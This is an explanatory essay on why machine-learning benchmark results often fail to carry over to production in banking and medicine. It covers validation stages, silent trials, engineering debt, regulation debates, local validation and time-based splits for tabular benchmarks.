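# The gap between benchmark results and production use of machine-learning models in regulated industries

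## What a benchmark shows and what a regulated deployment must show

Machine learning is a way of making software that learns a task from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers call the resulting program a model, and they compare models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a fixed scoring rule, such as several thousand X-rays with a radiologist's diagnosis for each, or a set of exam questions with an answer key. Because the data and the rule stay the same, different teams can compare their scores.

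Banks and hospitals often first take an interest in a model because of its high benchmark score. Before they can put it into production, meaning live use on real cases, they usually have a lot of checking and rebuilding to do, and the model may do worse there than it did on the benchmark.

A firm in a regulated industry cannot just switch on a new model and watch the results, as an online shop can with a recommendation model, because a public authority can require evidence that the firm's products or processes work and can stop it from using them without that evidence. Bank supervisors expect a bank to check the models behind its important decisions and to keep records of the checks. A company generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a medical device, including software that reads scans, in the United States. A medicines manufacturer must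 have documents that show inspectors that its process and the computers that run it produce every batch to specification. An aviation authority must certify an aircraft design, along with its safety-critical software, before an airline may carry passengers in it.

### How a benchmark score comes about

From here on, the example is an invented model that a software firm wants to sell to banks to flag suspicious online card payments. The firm has 50,000 past payments and knows which were frauds. It uses 40,000 as training data to set the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) and keeps the other 10,000 as held-out test data. It scores the model only on the held-out payments, since a model can do well on its training data by memorizing it.

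The test data contain 10,000 payments, of which 500 are frauds. That is far more than 10,000 ordinary payments would include, because the firm deliberately collected frauds to train the model. The model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold the firm picks. At that threshold, it flags 450 of the 500 frauds and 95 of the 9,500 genuine payments.

| Metric | What it measures | In the firm's test |
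| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of the frauds that the model flags | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of the genuine payments that it leaves alone | 9,405 / 9,500 = 99% |
| Precision | Share of the flags that are really frauds | 450 / 545 = 83% |

All three depend on the threshold. Researchers who want one number that covers every threshold report the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly picked fraud scores higher than a randomly picked genuine payment. For example, two frauds might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine payments 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fraud scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one fraud and one genuine payment, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a model that scores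 every fraud above every genuine payment gets 1.0.

Even if a fraud model's sensitivity and specificity carry over perfectly to live use, its precision can fall sharply because fraud is rarer there than in the benchmark. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), about 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, or 0.015%. For remote payments, such as those made online, the rate was 0.068%. (These figures count only frauds that went through, so the share of attempts is presumably higher.) At the remote rate, a million payments contain 680 frauds. The model flags 612 of them, along with 1% of the 999,320 genuine payments, or 9,993. Precision drops from 83% to about 6%, and the bank's analysts have to clear about 16 genuine payments for every fraud they catch.

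The AUC does not depend on how common fraud is, so it cannot show on its own what share of a model's alerts will be false. Accuracy is even less informative. If 0.07% of cases are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is right 99.93% of the time. Medical research has the same problem. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection in intensive care*, a review of models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), found AUCs that commonly ran from about 0.81 to 0.99, but only patchy reporting of precision and false-alert rates.

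### Tests on old data

Hospitals and banks take a new model through similar steps in roughly the same order. The table follows the card model, with a fictional European bank as the customer.

| Stage | Question | Who asks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective test | Does the model tell frauds from genuine payments in old data that it has not seen? | The developer, here the software firm |
| External validation | Does it still do so on another bank's payments, or a later year's? | An independent validator |
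| Silent trial | Does it work on tonight's payments, with the data and the time there are? | The customer, here the bank, with its validator |
| Approval | Is it good enough for this use, and within what limits? | The bank's approval committee; in some industries the regulator |
| Release | Does the installed system do what the tested one did? | The bank's technology staff |
| Monitoring | Is it still working? | The bank, then auditors and the regulator |
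| Change | How much of the earlier evidence still counts? | The validator again |

The software firm has already done its retrospective test. US bank regulators mention two kinds of retrospective test in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026): out-of-sample testing, on cases that the developer left out of training, and out-of-time testing, on cases from a later period. The out-of-time test is harder for a fraud model to pass because fraudsters change their methods.

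A developer can pass this stage with a useless model. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, complain that many medical studies predict whatever outcome the hospital's records happen to contain, which can leave the doctor with a prediction they can't act on. For the card model, someone has to decide what the bank does when a payment is flagged. A precision of 6% could be tolerable if the bank asks the cardholder for a code, but unacceptable if it refuses the payment.

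External validation tests the finished model on data from a place or period that the developer did not use to build it. Here the bank might give its validator six months of the bank's own past payments. Bank regulators use the broader term "model validation" for a critical check that a model works for its intended use. The US agencies divide it into an assessment of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with what happened, and ongoing monitoring. They want "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Effective challenge is harder when the bank buys a model, because the seller may not disclose the code, training data or method. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI (models that produce text or images) because the technology is new and changing fast.

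Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is firmer than the US agencies about who reviews a model. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, defines the developer, reviewer, approver and user of a model separately and expects the review to be independent of development. The US agencies put more weight on the rigor of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organization.

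External validation is rare in medicine. Deng and colleagues cite a survey of 220 systematic reviews covering 10,462 algorithms, fewer than 1% of which had a reported external validation. External validation is also limited because it still uses old data. The bank's validator cannot learn from past payments whether the merchant's details reach the model before the payment has to go through, or whether the fraud analysts will take any notice of the flags.

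### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but the people who make the decisions do not see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as other names for it. The invented bank would keep using its old fraud rules for a couple of months, so the new model's mistakes would not block any customer's payment. It would store the new model's score for every payment and compare the scores with the frauds that cardholders report afterwards.

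One such trial, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, found that a model performed far worse on new patients than on its original data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On a random fifth of the 1,643 kidneys in the original data, it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, the model ran silently on 523 kidneys from new patients. It marked every kidney as needing surgery, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%, and its AUC was 0.50.

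The team first suspected that the patients were different. The new infants were younger, 35 weeks on average against 61, and their right kidney was affected more often, but adding age and side to the model moved the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem turned out to be the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84 for the version of the model that used images alone. After the team retrained the model on both sets of data, that version reached 0.92 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

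The 0.92 is the more trustworthy figure because the team found the JPEG fix using the first trial's data. But the model had not returned to its original performance. At the threshold the team had chosen, specificity was 52% in the second trial, against 69% in the original test, while sensitivity was 99%. The model would still have flagged about half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. No amount of testing on the original files could have revealed the file problem.

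Developers can also check practical matters in a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists several for a model that recommends heart drugs: whether the data are available, how many values are missing, how long a prediction takes, and how often the model encounters a kind of patient it cannot handle. Some trials are quite large. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that ran for the first six months of 2024 and covered 1,052 admissions. The quality of trials varies, though. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and reports finding no formal guidelines for running one. Most of the studies reported an AUC or a similar metric,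 but far fewer compared the model's outputs with what happened in the clinic, which is the main use of a silent trial.

### Approval, release and what comes after

The bank's committee now has to decide whether to approve the model, using an acceptance criterion it should have set before the silent trial began. The criterion might be, for instance, that the model flags at least 85% of frauds and produces no more flags a day than the analysts can handle. OSFI lets institutions approve a model with known weaknesses if they add controls to compensate or justify using it as it is. The US agencies generally expect banks to validate a model before first use, but accept that an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. In that case, the bank should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

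Bank supervisors do not normally approve a fraud model themselves, but review how the bank approved it. Medical device regulators do make the decision themselves, but their authorization is weaker evidence than many people would assume. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), researchers found that only three of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

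When a model is released, its output begins to affect real decisions. OSFI expects tests in the production environment at this stage, and expects production data to be consistent with the data used to develop the model. The Toronto image files are an example of why this matters.

Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a model in use to catch drift, a change over time in the data the model receives or in how well it performs. Deng and colleagues want hospitals to track performance for different groups of patients and also calibration. For the card model, tracking calibration would mean checking that about 20% of the payments with a score of 0.2 are frauds. The European Union's payment-security rules (2023) let a payment company skip an extra identity check on payments that it assesses as low-risk, but an auditor must examine its method, model and reported fraud rates at least once a year. In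 the first year, the auditor must come from outside the company. Little research has been published on how well monitoring works in practice. In medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found just 18 empirical studies of AI systems after the development stage, and only some of those followed a system in live use.

Change control requires staff to document and assess every change to a validated system and retest it where needed. OSFI's list of events that should prompt a new review includes changed parameters, new data sources and a breach of a performance threshold. Retraining changes a model's parameters, so it should prompt a review. This is hard to reconcile with automatic retraining, which engineers regard as good practice. *Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reserves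 its top grade for projects that monitor a model continuously and retrain it automatically when its performance drops, and gives that grade to 13 of the 19 health-care projects it reviews. A firm can avoid the conflict by using a static model, whose parameters stay frozen while it is in use, but the model will slowly go out of date.

Few medical models reach live use. Deng and colleagues report that researchers had published nearly 250,000 papers on new clinical prediction models by 2024. They compare this with one review that found 86 randomized trials of clinical machine-learning systems and another that found 56 prognostic models in practical use. The reviews cover different things, so these counts don't give a success rate, nor do they show that the other models would have failed. Deng and colleagues suspect that in many studies, researchers never planned for live use. But the Toronto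 model did fail on live patients after a respectable test result, and its developers know this only because they went on to the next stage. The question is why good scores so often do not carry over to live use, and what evidence could show that they have for a particular model in a particular bank or hospital.

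## Four explanations of the gap

There are four main explanations for why good scores so often fail to carry over to live use. Some researchers blame the tests. Many engineers blame the software around the model. The US government and its supporters think the models are ready but held back by rules and habits. A fourth group, mostly in medicine, doubts that any general test can predict how a model will do on a particular hospital's patients. Few people believe only one of these explanations, but they lead to different advice about whether the invented bank should spend its budget on better test data, software engineers, lawyers or a longer silent trial.

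### The tests are at fault

Benchmark reformers treat a benchmark score as a measurement, and they think many benchmarks measure badly. One common fault is leakage, where the training or test data contain information the model would not have in real use. Suppose a thief uses one stolen card for thirty payments in an afternoon. If the software firm splits its payments at random, some of the thirty will end up in the training data and others in the test data, and the model can score well by recognizing the card. Next month the thief will have a different card, so recognizing the old one won't help. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, report leakage in research from 17 fields. They want researchers to fill in a standard form, the model info sheet, with the details a reader needs to spot leakage.

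An out-of-time test, which benchmark researchers call a time-based split, would solve the stolen-card problem. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) complain in *TabReD* that academic benchmarks for tabular data (rows and columns, like a bank's payment records) rarely use one, although it is standard practice in industry. If faults like these explain the gap, researchers can close it themselves by building better benchmarks.

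Benchmarks for language models also have a problem with construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 of these benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten used a complete real-world task, and only about half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show how the model will handle the awkward numbers in an accountant's work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) takes up a similar complaint by Narayanan and Kapoor about professional exams, that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

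Bean and colleagues also found that only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models. This is a problem for buyers who choose the top model on a leaderboard. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so one that gets 81% may be no better.

Even after a firm removes leaks and chooses realistic tasks, its model can still fail because of underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Suppose the firm trains its fraud model five times on the same payments and changes only the random numbers that set the starting parameters. All five models might reach the same AUC on the held-out payments, even though one relies mostly on the amount and another on the time of day.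 The firm can't tell them apart by their scores, so its choice among them is effectively random. If the bank's customers shop at unusual hours, the model that relies on the time of day will do badly and the others may be fine. The paper distinguishes underspecification from an ordinary mismatch between the training data and real use, which would make all five models fail in the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues propose stress tests as a remedy and review three types. A developer can test the model separately on different groups, such as new and old customers. The developer can change the whole test set in a specific way, for example by moving every payment six hours later. Or the developer can change one detail of a single payment that should make no difference, such as capital letters in the merchant's name, and see whether the model's score changes. The researchers expect that choosing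 among models this way need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test, because the candidates are already equally accurate on it.

That view is optimistic about testing, but it gives little support to the idea that better benchmarks would close the gap. D'Amour and colleagues want developers to get good at writing stress tests for each application "rather than standardizing on specific benchmarks". A bank that followed their advice would write its own tests, which is close to what the advocates of local evidence want.

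The Toronto kidney model is also a difficult case for the reformers. It failed on new patients largely because their images came in a different file format. The reformers can reply that saving the test images in another format is an easy stress test, but somebody would have had to think of it. A fair trial of a repaired benchmark could do more damage to their explanation. The benchmark would be leak-free, split by time and built from industrial data. If its top models disappointed their users as often as the old leaders did, the tests were not the main problem.

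### The model is a small part of the system

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for the rework that a shortcut will eventually require, which grows the longer a team puts it off. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) applied the term to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Writing from experience at Google, they argued that only a tiny fraction of the code in many of these systems does any learning or predicting. The rest collects and checks data, runs the model for its users and monitors what happens. As a rough guess, they suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages.

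Sculley and colleagues think technical debt is worse in machine learning than in ordinary software because a model's behavior depends on its data, and engineers can't isolate data the way they isolate a piece of code. They summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose one input to the fraud model is a risk rating for each merchant, which another team at the bank produces. The ratings have always run too high, and the model has learned to discount them. When the other team corrects the ratings, the model keeps discounting them and starts to miss frauds, even though nobody has changed the model or its code.

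Changes to a model can also cause problems in other systems that use its output. Another department might quietly start using the fraud scores to set customers' credit limits, and an update that is harmless to fraud detection would then change lending decisions. Retraining can cause a similar problem within the fraud system itself. If the bank flags payments that score above 0.7 and then retrains the model, a score of 0.7 may no longer indicate the same risk of fraud.

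Benchmarks leave out the work of preparing data, because the researcher starts from a finished table. Sculley and colleagues list small data problems that engineers have to deal with in production. One input was logged wrongly for a few days in September. Another isn't available in production, so the engineers need a substitute. A third is useful, but using it rules out a fourth because there isn't time to compute both. Each problem is trivial by itself, but the model's accuracy in use depends on whether somebody has dealt with them all.

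Later surveys support the general picture. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2020), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, reviewed published accounts of live systems and found problems at every stage, from collecting data to updating the model. Developers building a system to choose which buildings Atlanta's fire department should inspect had to combine 12 datasets and spent a lot of time matching addresses written in different ways. Airbnb's search team failed several times to deploy a complex neural network, then launched a much simpler one, with a single hidden layer of 32 units, and built up from there. After 150 deployments, Booking.com reported that a better model often did not bring in more business, partly because the models optimized proxies such as clicks, which did not reliably lead to bookings.

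Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, asked 13 practitioners what they change when a prototype becomes a product. Most prototypes begin in a computational notebook, a document in which a data scientist runs code piece by piece, looks at each result and notices odd values. Once the code runs unattended, engineers have to build something that will detect those values. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt" and count 23 kinds of change involved in doing it, including data checks, alerts, logs and audit trails. They think the work is a normal part of moving to production and not a sign that the data scientists were careless.

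A bank or hospital has to do all this and also document it for its auditors. Some of the requirements conflict. For example, privacy rules may stop a team from recording the data it needs to see that the model's predictions have gone wrong. Monitoring also takes money, computing, storage and human attention, and it adds delay, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026).

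The case for the engineering explanation has weak points. Sculley and colleagues were writing about maintenance, and they described building and deploying these systems as relatively fast and cheap, which doesn't seem true of hospitals. Paleyes and colleagues declined to rank the problems they found, so their survey can't show that engineering matters most. Shome and colleagues interviewed people who build these systems, all of them in Europe, and people tend to notice the problems they work on. There is good evidence that the engineering takes a lot of work, but less evidence that it determines how well the model performs. The explanation would be much weaker if firms that put a higher-scoring model into an otherwise unchanged system regularly got the improvement they expected from the benchmark. That would show that the model matters a great deal, even if it makes up little of the code.

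### Rules and institutions lag behind the models

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. In a line quoted by DHInsights, the White House wrote that the bottleneck "is not necessarily the availability of models" but how slowly large, established sectors such as health care adopt them. It blamed distrust, poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

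The White House's AI Action Plan called for a "try-first" culture. According to Fierce Healthcare's *White House releases AI Action Plan, looks to speed adoption in healthcare*, federal agencies would set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision before meeting every normal requirement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, would bring together people from health care and other fields to agree on AI standards and measure how much AI raises productivity.

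The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that had sent the government two filings, defended the try-first idea in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The White House collected other endorsements in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). One supporter asked Congress to write the policies into law so that more industries would adopt AI. Anthropic, which sells AI models, welcomed the plan's attention to infrastructure and federal adoption of AI.

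The best argument for this position is that waiting does harm. If the hypothetical model would catch frauds that the bank's old rules miss, every month of review lets those frauds through. People blame reviewers for approving a bad model but not for the delay, because nobody can point to a particular customer whom earlier approval would have protected. Reviewers will therefore tend to ask for too much evidence, and it is reasonable for a government to push the other way.

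Legislation also often can't keep up with machine learning and may be out of date by the time it appears, according to Paleyes and colleagues. They cite a team working on health care in Japan that found it exceptionally hard to keep pace with the technology because of the reviews, software updates and rounds of data collection that the rules required. The US guidance on bank models leaves out generative AI, so a bank that wants to use a language model to read merchants' descriptions must work out for itself what an examiner is likely to accept.

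The White House listed both slow rules and unclear rules as complaints, but simply cutting regulation could fix the first and make the second worse. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed 14 people in the European Union who work with data in regulated settings, many of them in finance or auditing. Two laws came up throughout: the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data, and the AI Act, which sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Both state principles, such as that data must be accurate and that a company may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for. Engineers need specifics, such as a maximum share of missing values or a date on which to delete a table, and the lawyers and engineers were often unsure whose job it was to supply them. The interviewees wanted to know which checks and documents would count as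 enough evidence, which would take more detailed rules, or at least more detailed advice.

The gap also appears where rules are light, which suggests that rules don't cause most of it. Booking.com and Airbnb did not need a regulator's permission to change their search results, and they still ran into trouble. Just over half of the practitioners in the study by Shome and colleagues worked for technology companies, and the list of 23 changes comes largely from them. The Toronto model failed before any regulator could delay it.

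This suggests that at least some of the lost performance has nothing to do with rules, but it doesn't refute the claim about adoption, since a rule can delay a model that works well. The sandboxes could provide a better test. The White House would have a strong case if hospitals in a sandbox skipped some of the usual checks and their models still performed as well as the old tests had predicted. If the models did worse than predicted and the skipped checks would have revealed it, the rules were serving a purpose.

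### Only evidence from the place of use will do

After external validation, researchers are supposed to study whether a medical model helps patients, but they seldom do, so external validation ends up as the final test. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, think it is the wrong test. Good results on one or two outside datasets show that a model works in one or two other places, but the next hospital will differ from those too.

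*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect a model's performance to vary: patients differ from one hospital to the next, hospitals measure things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time. A single figure for a model's accuracy is therefore misleading.

Youssef and colleagues also distinguish between biological inputs, such as a blood test result, and operational inputs, which depend on how a hospital runs, such as how often its nurses order the test. A model that predicts hospital readmissions uses many operational inputs. If it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they say, one would have to ask how, given such different patients, care and record-keeping. They don't consider general validity a sensible aim for such a model.

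They also point out that a prediction has no effect until somebody acts on it, and people act differently. For example, one bank might refuse flagged payments while another only asks the customer for a code. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) extends the point to generative AI in schools and hospitals, where benchmark scores are often a poor guide to whether people learn more or make better decisions with the system.

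Youssef and colleagues propose recurring local validation. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs a silent trial, and the developers adjust the model using data from that trial. After release, the hospital repeats the evaluation regularly for as long as it uses the model. Technology companies already monitor and retrain their models like this. Epic, a large supplier of medical software, has moved in the same direction. After criticism of how its sepsis model performed locally, it said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

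One problem with the proposal is that if developers adjust the model after the silent trial, the version that goes live has not been through the trial. The Toronto team dealt with this by running a second silent trial, which takes more months. In a bank, each adjustment would also trigger the change-control process, and yearly adjustments at every customer would create a lot of work for validators.

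Many hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. If a hospital sees 50 patients a year with some condition and the model catches 45 of them, the model's measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The hospital would have little chance of noticing a drop from 90% to 82% within a year. A general test with thousands of patients gives a much more precise estimate, but it may not apply to that hospital.

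Another explanation is how staff respond to the model's output, which Youssef and colleagues give as a major reason for testing locally. A silent trial can't measure this because staff never see the output. The hospital learns how its doctors react only after it switches the model on, so it has to rely more on later rounds of evaluation than on the first.

Other medical researchers would keep external validation and add local checks to it. *From bedside to bench* agrees that no tool is ever fully validated, but treats external validation as essential for any tool that will be used outside the place where it was developed. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests that the evidence needed should depend on the planned use. A hospital that builds a model for itself can rely mostly on tests with its own later patients,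 followed by a silent trial, while a company that sells to hundreds of hospitals needs to show that its model works in other hospitals. Keeping external validation seems the more practical position, because a hospital choosing among ten products can't run a silent trial of each and needs some way to draw up a shortlist.

The value of local validation depends on how much results differ between hospitals, which researchers can measure. If the result at a new hospital could usually be predicted closely from external tests at a dozen others, local trials would rarely change a decision and hospitals could skip most of them.

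### Where the explanations part

The four groups agree on a lot. None of them defends leaky data or thinks a bank should install a model without reviewing it first. They disagree, or at least expect different things, on eight points.

1. Whether benchmark rankings hold on production data. The reformers expect a clean test on later data to put the right model on top. Youssef and colleagues have reason to expect a different winner in different places, and many engineers doubt that the winner matters much.

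2. How far limits on latency, memory and cost decide the choice of model. If the bank has a few dozen milliseconds to approve a payment, it may have to drop the most accurate model before it compares any scores. A better benchmark would not help, unless it measured speed as well.

3. Whether the live data pipeline supplies what the developers tested the model on. Engineers put much of the blame here. A reformer would have to show that a stress test could have caught the fault beforehand.

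4. What legal limits on data use cost. Those who want looser rules think the limits make models worse. The limits may also cost evidence, because a hospital that has deleted its records can't use them to retest a model.

5. Whether the same input must always give the same output. Regulators who insist on this will keep out many generative models, which is what manufacturers and regulators are arguing about in the dispute over generative AI in medicines manufacturing. One side sees a habit left over from older software, and the other sees a condition for checking anything at all.

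6. Whether a contract or a rule can guarantee a minimum performance. A bank would like its supplier to promise that the model will catch 85% of frauds. If Van Calster and colleagues are right that performance varies with place and time, the supplier can't honestly promise this before the model has run at that bank.

7. Whether evidence gathered before release predicts performance in use. Everybody has something at stake here. If tests on old data predict live results well, the White House is right that hospitals and banks could move faster. If only silent trials do, Youssef and colleagues are right and much of the current paperwork is beside the point.

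8. What a system in use can show about its own errors. Recurring validation works only if somebody eventually learns the right answers. When the bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was a fraud.

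## Do benchmark rankings hold on production data?

A bank that buys the top model on a benchmark relies more on the models' ranking than on their exact scores. If every model does a little worse on live payments but the best one stays the best, the bank has still chosen well. Tabular data is the easiest place to check whether rankings hold, because researchers can run the same methods on academic datasets and on industry records. Rubachev and colleagues at the Russian technology company Yandex did this in TabReD, first posted in 2024.

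### Leaks in the academic datasets

A review of 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks found leakage in 11. Another 13 were artificial or of unknown origin, and 25 weren't really tables (some were images turned into rows of numbers). Among the datasets without these faults, 53 held records from different times, so the patterns in them might drift. Only 15 of those included the dates needed for a time-based split, so researchers could not test on later data with the other 38.

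One of the leaky datasets is about bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. It has 17,379 rows, one for nearly every hour of 2011 and 2012, and the task is to predict how many bikes are in use from the time and the weather. Suppose a researcher puts a random 80% of the rows in the training data, and the model has to predict the count for 3 p.m. on June 12, 2012. There is a 96% chance that the training data include the count for 2 p.m. or 4 p.m. that day. If those counts were 310 and 350, a guess of 330 would probably be close, even if the model had learned nothing about how weather affects cycling. A city planning for next Tuesday has neither count, so the model's errors will be larger than in the test. The researcher could avoid this leak by training on 2011 and most of 2012 and testing on the last few months.

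Leakage can also rank the wrong model first, because some methods exploit it better than others. One dataset is used to predict how many comments a Facebook post will attract, and it includes the same material recorded at several points in time. TabR, a retrieval model, predicts by looking up the most similar training rows. After a random split, it could look up near-copies of the test rows, and its score improved enormously. A method that doesn't look up individual rows would gain less from the same leak.

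A random split is sometimes appropriate. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a large benchmark for tabular data, gives the example of two people working with the same card payments. One looks for undetected fraud in past payments and can use a random split, because the payments to check come from the same period as the training data. A time-based split would make this person's model look too bad. The other wants to stop new fraud as it happens and needs a time-based split, because a random split would make the model look too good. The invented bank is in the second person's position.

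### Eight datasets from industry

TabReD replaces the academic datasets with eight from industry, all with dates. Four come from competitions that companies ran on the website Kaggle and cover loan defaults, Moscow house prices, home insurance sales and whether shoppers will use a discount offer. The other four come from live systems at a large technology company and involve predicting restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, driving times and the temperature. The median dataset has 261 columns, against 10 to 23 in the older benchmarks, because companies put a lot of work into calculating extra inputs.

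Rubachev and colleagues split each dataset by date into three parts. They trained the models on the oldest part, used the next part (the validation data) to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested on the newest. They ran each of 18 methods 15 times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Then they ranked the methods on each dataset, taking account of the spread between runs.

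| Method | How it works | Average rank (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of networks with number encoding | Averages the outputs of several networks | 2.4 |
| XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost | Add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones | 2.9, 3.1, 3.4 |
| Network with number encoding | Turns each number into several inputs before passing it to a neural network | 3.8 |
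| Plain neural network | Passes the columns through a few layers | 5.0 |
| ModernNCA, TabR | Look up similar training rows | 5.6, 6.0 |
| Plain network with longer training | Trains for longer on altered copies of the rows | 6.0, 6.8 |
| Linear model | Gives each column a fixed weight | 8.8 |

On TabReD, boosted trees (XGBoost and its relatives) did well, as did two fairly simple improvements to neural networks (ensembles and number encoding). The two retrieval models had beaten boosted trees by a sizeable margin on the academic datasets, but here both ranked below a plain neural network. The longer training recipes, which had helped on older benchmarks, mostly did not help on TabReD.

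Rubachev and colleagues also ran four of the methods on three time-based splits of each dataset and on three random splits of the same size. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on the time-based splits for six of the eight datasets. The researchers suspect that boosted trees exploited leakage between neighboring dates in the random splits. On the weather data, TabR beat XGBoost on the random splits but not on the time-based ones.

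The paper offers two reasons for the retrieval models' fall in the rankings. Old rows may look similar to a new case but have outcomes that no longer apply, and hundreds of overlapping or useless columns make it harder to tell which rows are similar. The paper doesn't separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from time and how much from the number of columns.

The differences in score are modest. On the loan data, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.867, the plain network 0.855, ModernNCA 0.853 and TabR 0.850. A lender that picked one of the retrieval models because of its academic results would have had an AUC about 0.015 lower than with XGBoost. On the discount offers, the plain network scored higher than XGBoost, 0.602 to 0.576, though neither is much better than guessing. TabReD has no medical data.

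### How the choice of validation data affects the result

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, attribute some of the loss on TabReD to how Rubachev and colleagues trained the models. Suppose the software firm has payments from January to December and wants to test a model on the following three months. If it splits the data as TabReD did, it might train on January to September and validate on October to December. The model then never learns from the last three months before the test, when the fraudsters' methods were most like the ones it will face.

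Cai and Ye kept the test data the same and changed only how they divided the earlier data. They first chose the validation rows at random from the whole earlier period, so that the training data ran up to the start of the test period. Results improved by 2.17% on average across 11 methods. This is consistent with the warnings about random splits, because those concern test data, and the test data here still came from a later period.

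To find out why, Cai and Ye varied one thing at a time with three of the methods. Closing the gap between the training data and the test improved results by 1.62%. Results improved by another 0.59% when the validation data was about as far from the training data as the test data would be. They then designed a split that does both by validating on the oldest data and training on everything since. The firm in the example might validate on January to March and train on April to December. The model then faces a three-month jump backwards in validation and forwards in the test, which Cai and Ye assume are about equally hard. Their split improved results by 2.18%.

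The paper concludes that retrieval models can become practically useful again with the right training, but its table only partly supports this. A plain neural network gained 4.3% from the random validation data, more than ModernNCA (2.5%) or TabR (2.0%). ModernNCA finished in the middle of the 11 methods, and TabR had an average rank of about 8 under either split. CatBoost ranked first and XGBoost second under the new split.

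Cai and Ye also gave the models encodings of daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles, which improved three neural networks by about half a percent on average. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) goes further by letting a network adjust to the period a row comes from. This improved a plain network by 2.09% and other models by less. Ensembles without this adjustment still performed strongly.

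This result creates a problem for a bank because the newest payments are the best data for both training and out-of-time testing. If the firm selling the model holds them back for the validator, the model is slightly worse. If it retrains on all the data after validation, the bank installs a model that the validator never tested.

### Foundation models for tables

Many researchers have since moved on to tabular foundation models. A developer trains such a model once on a very large number of tables. A bank would then give it past payments with known outcomes, along with new payments, and the model would predict the outcomes of the new ones without further training.

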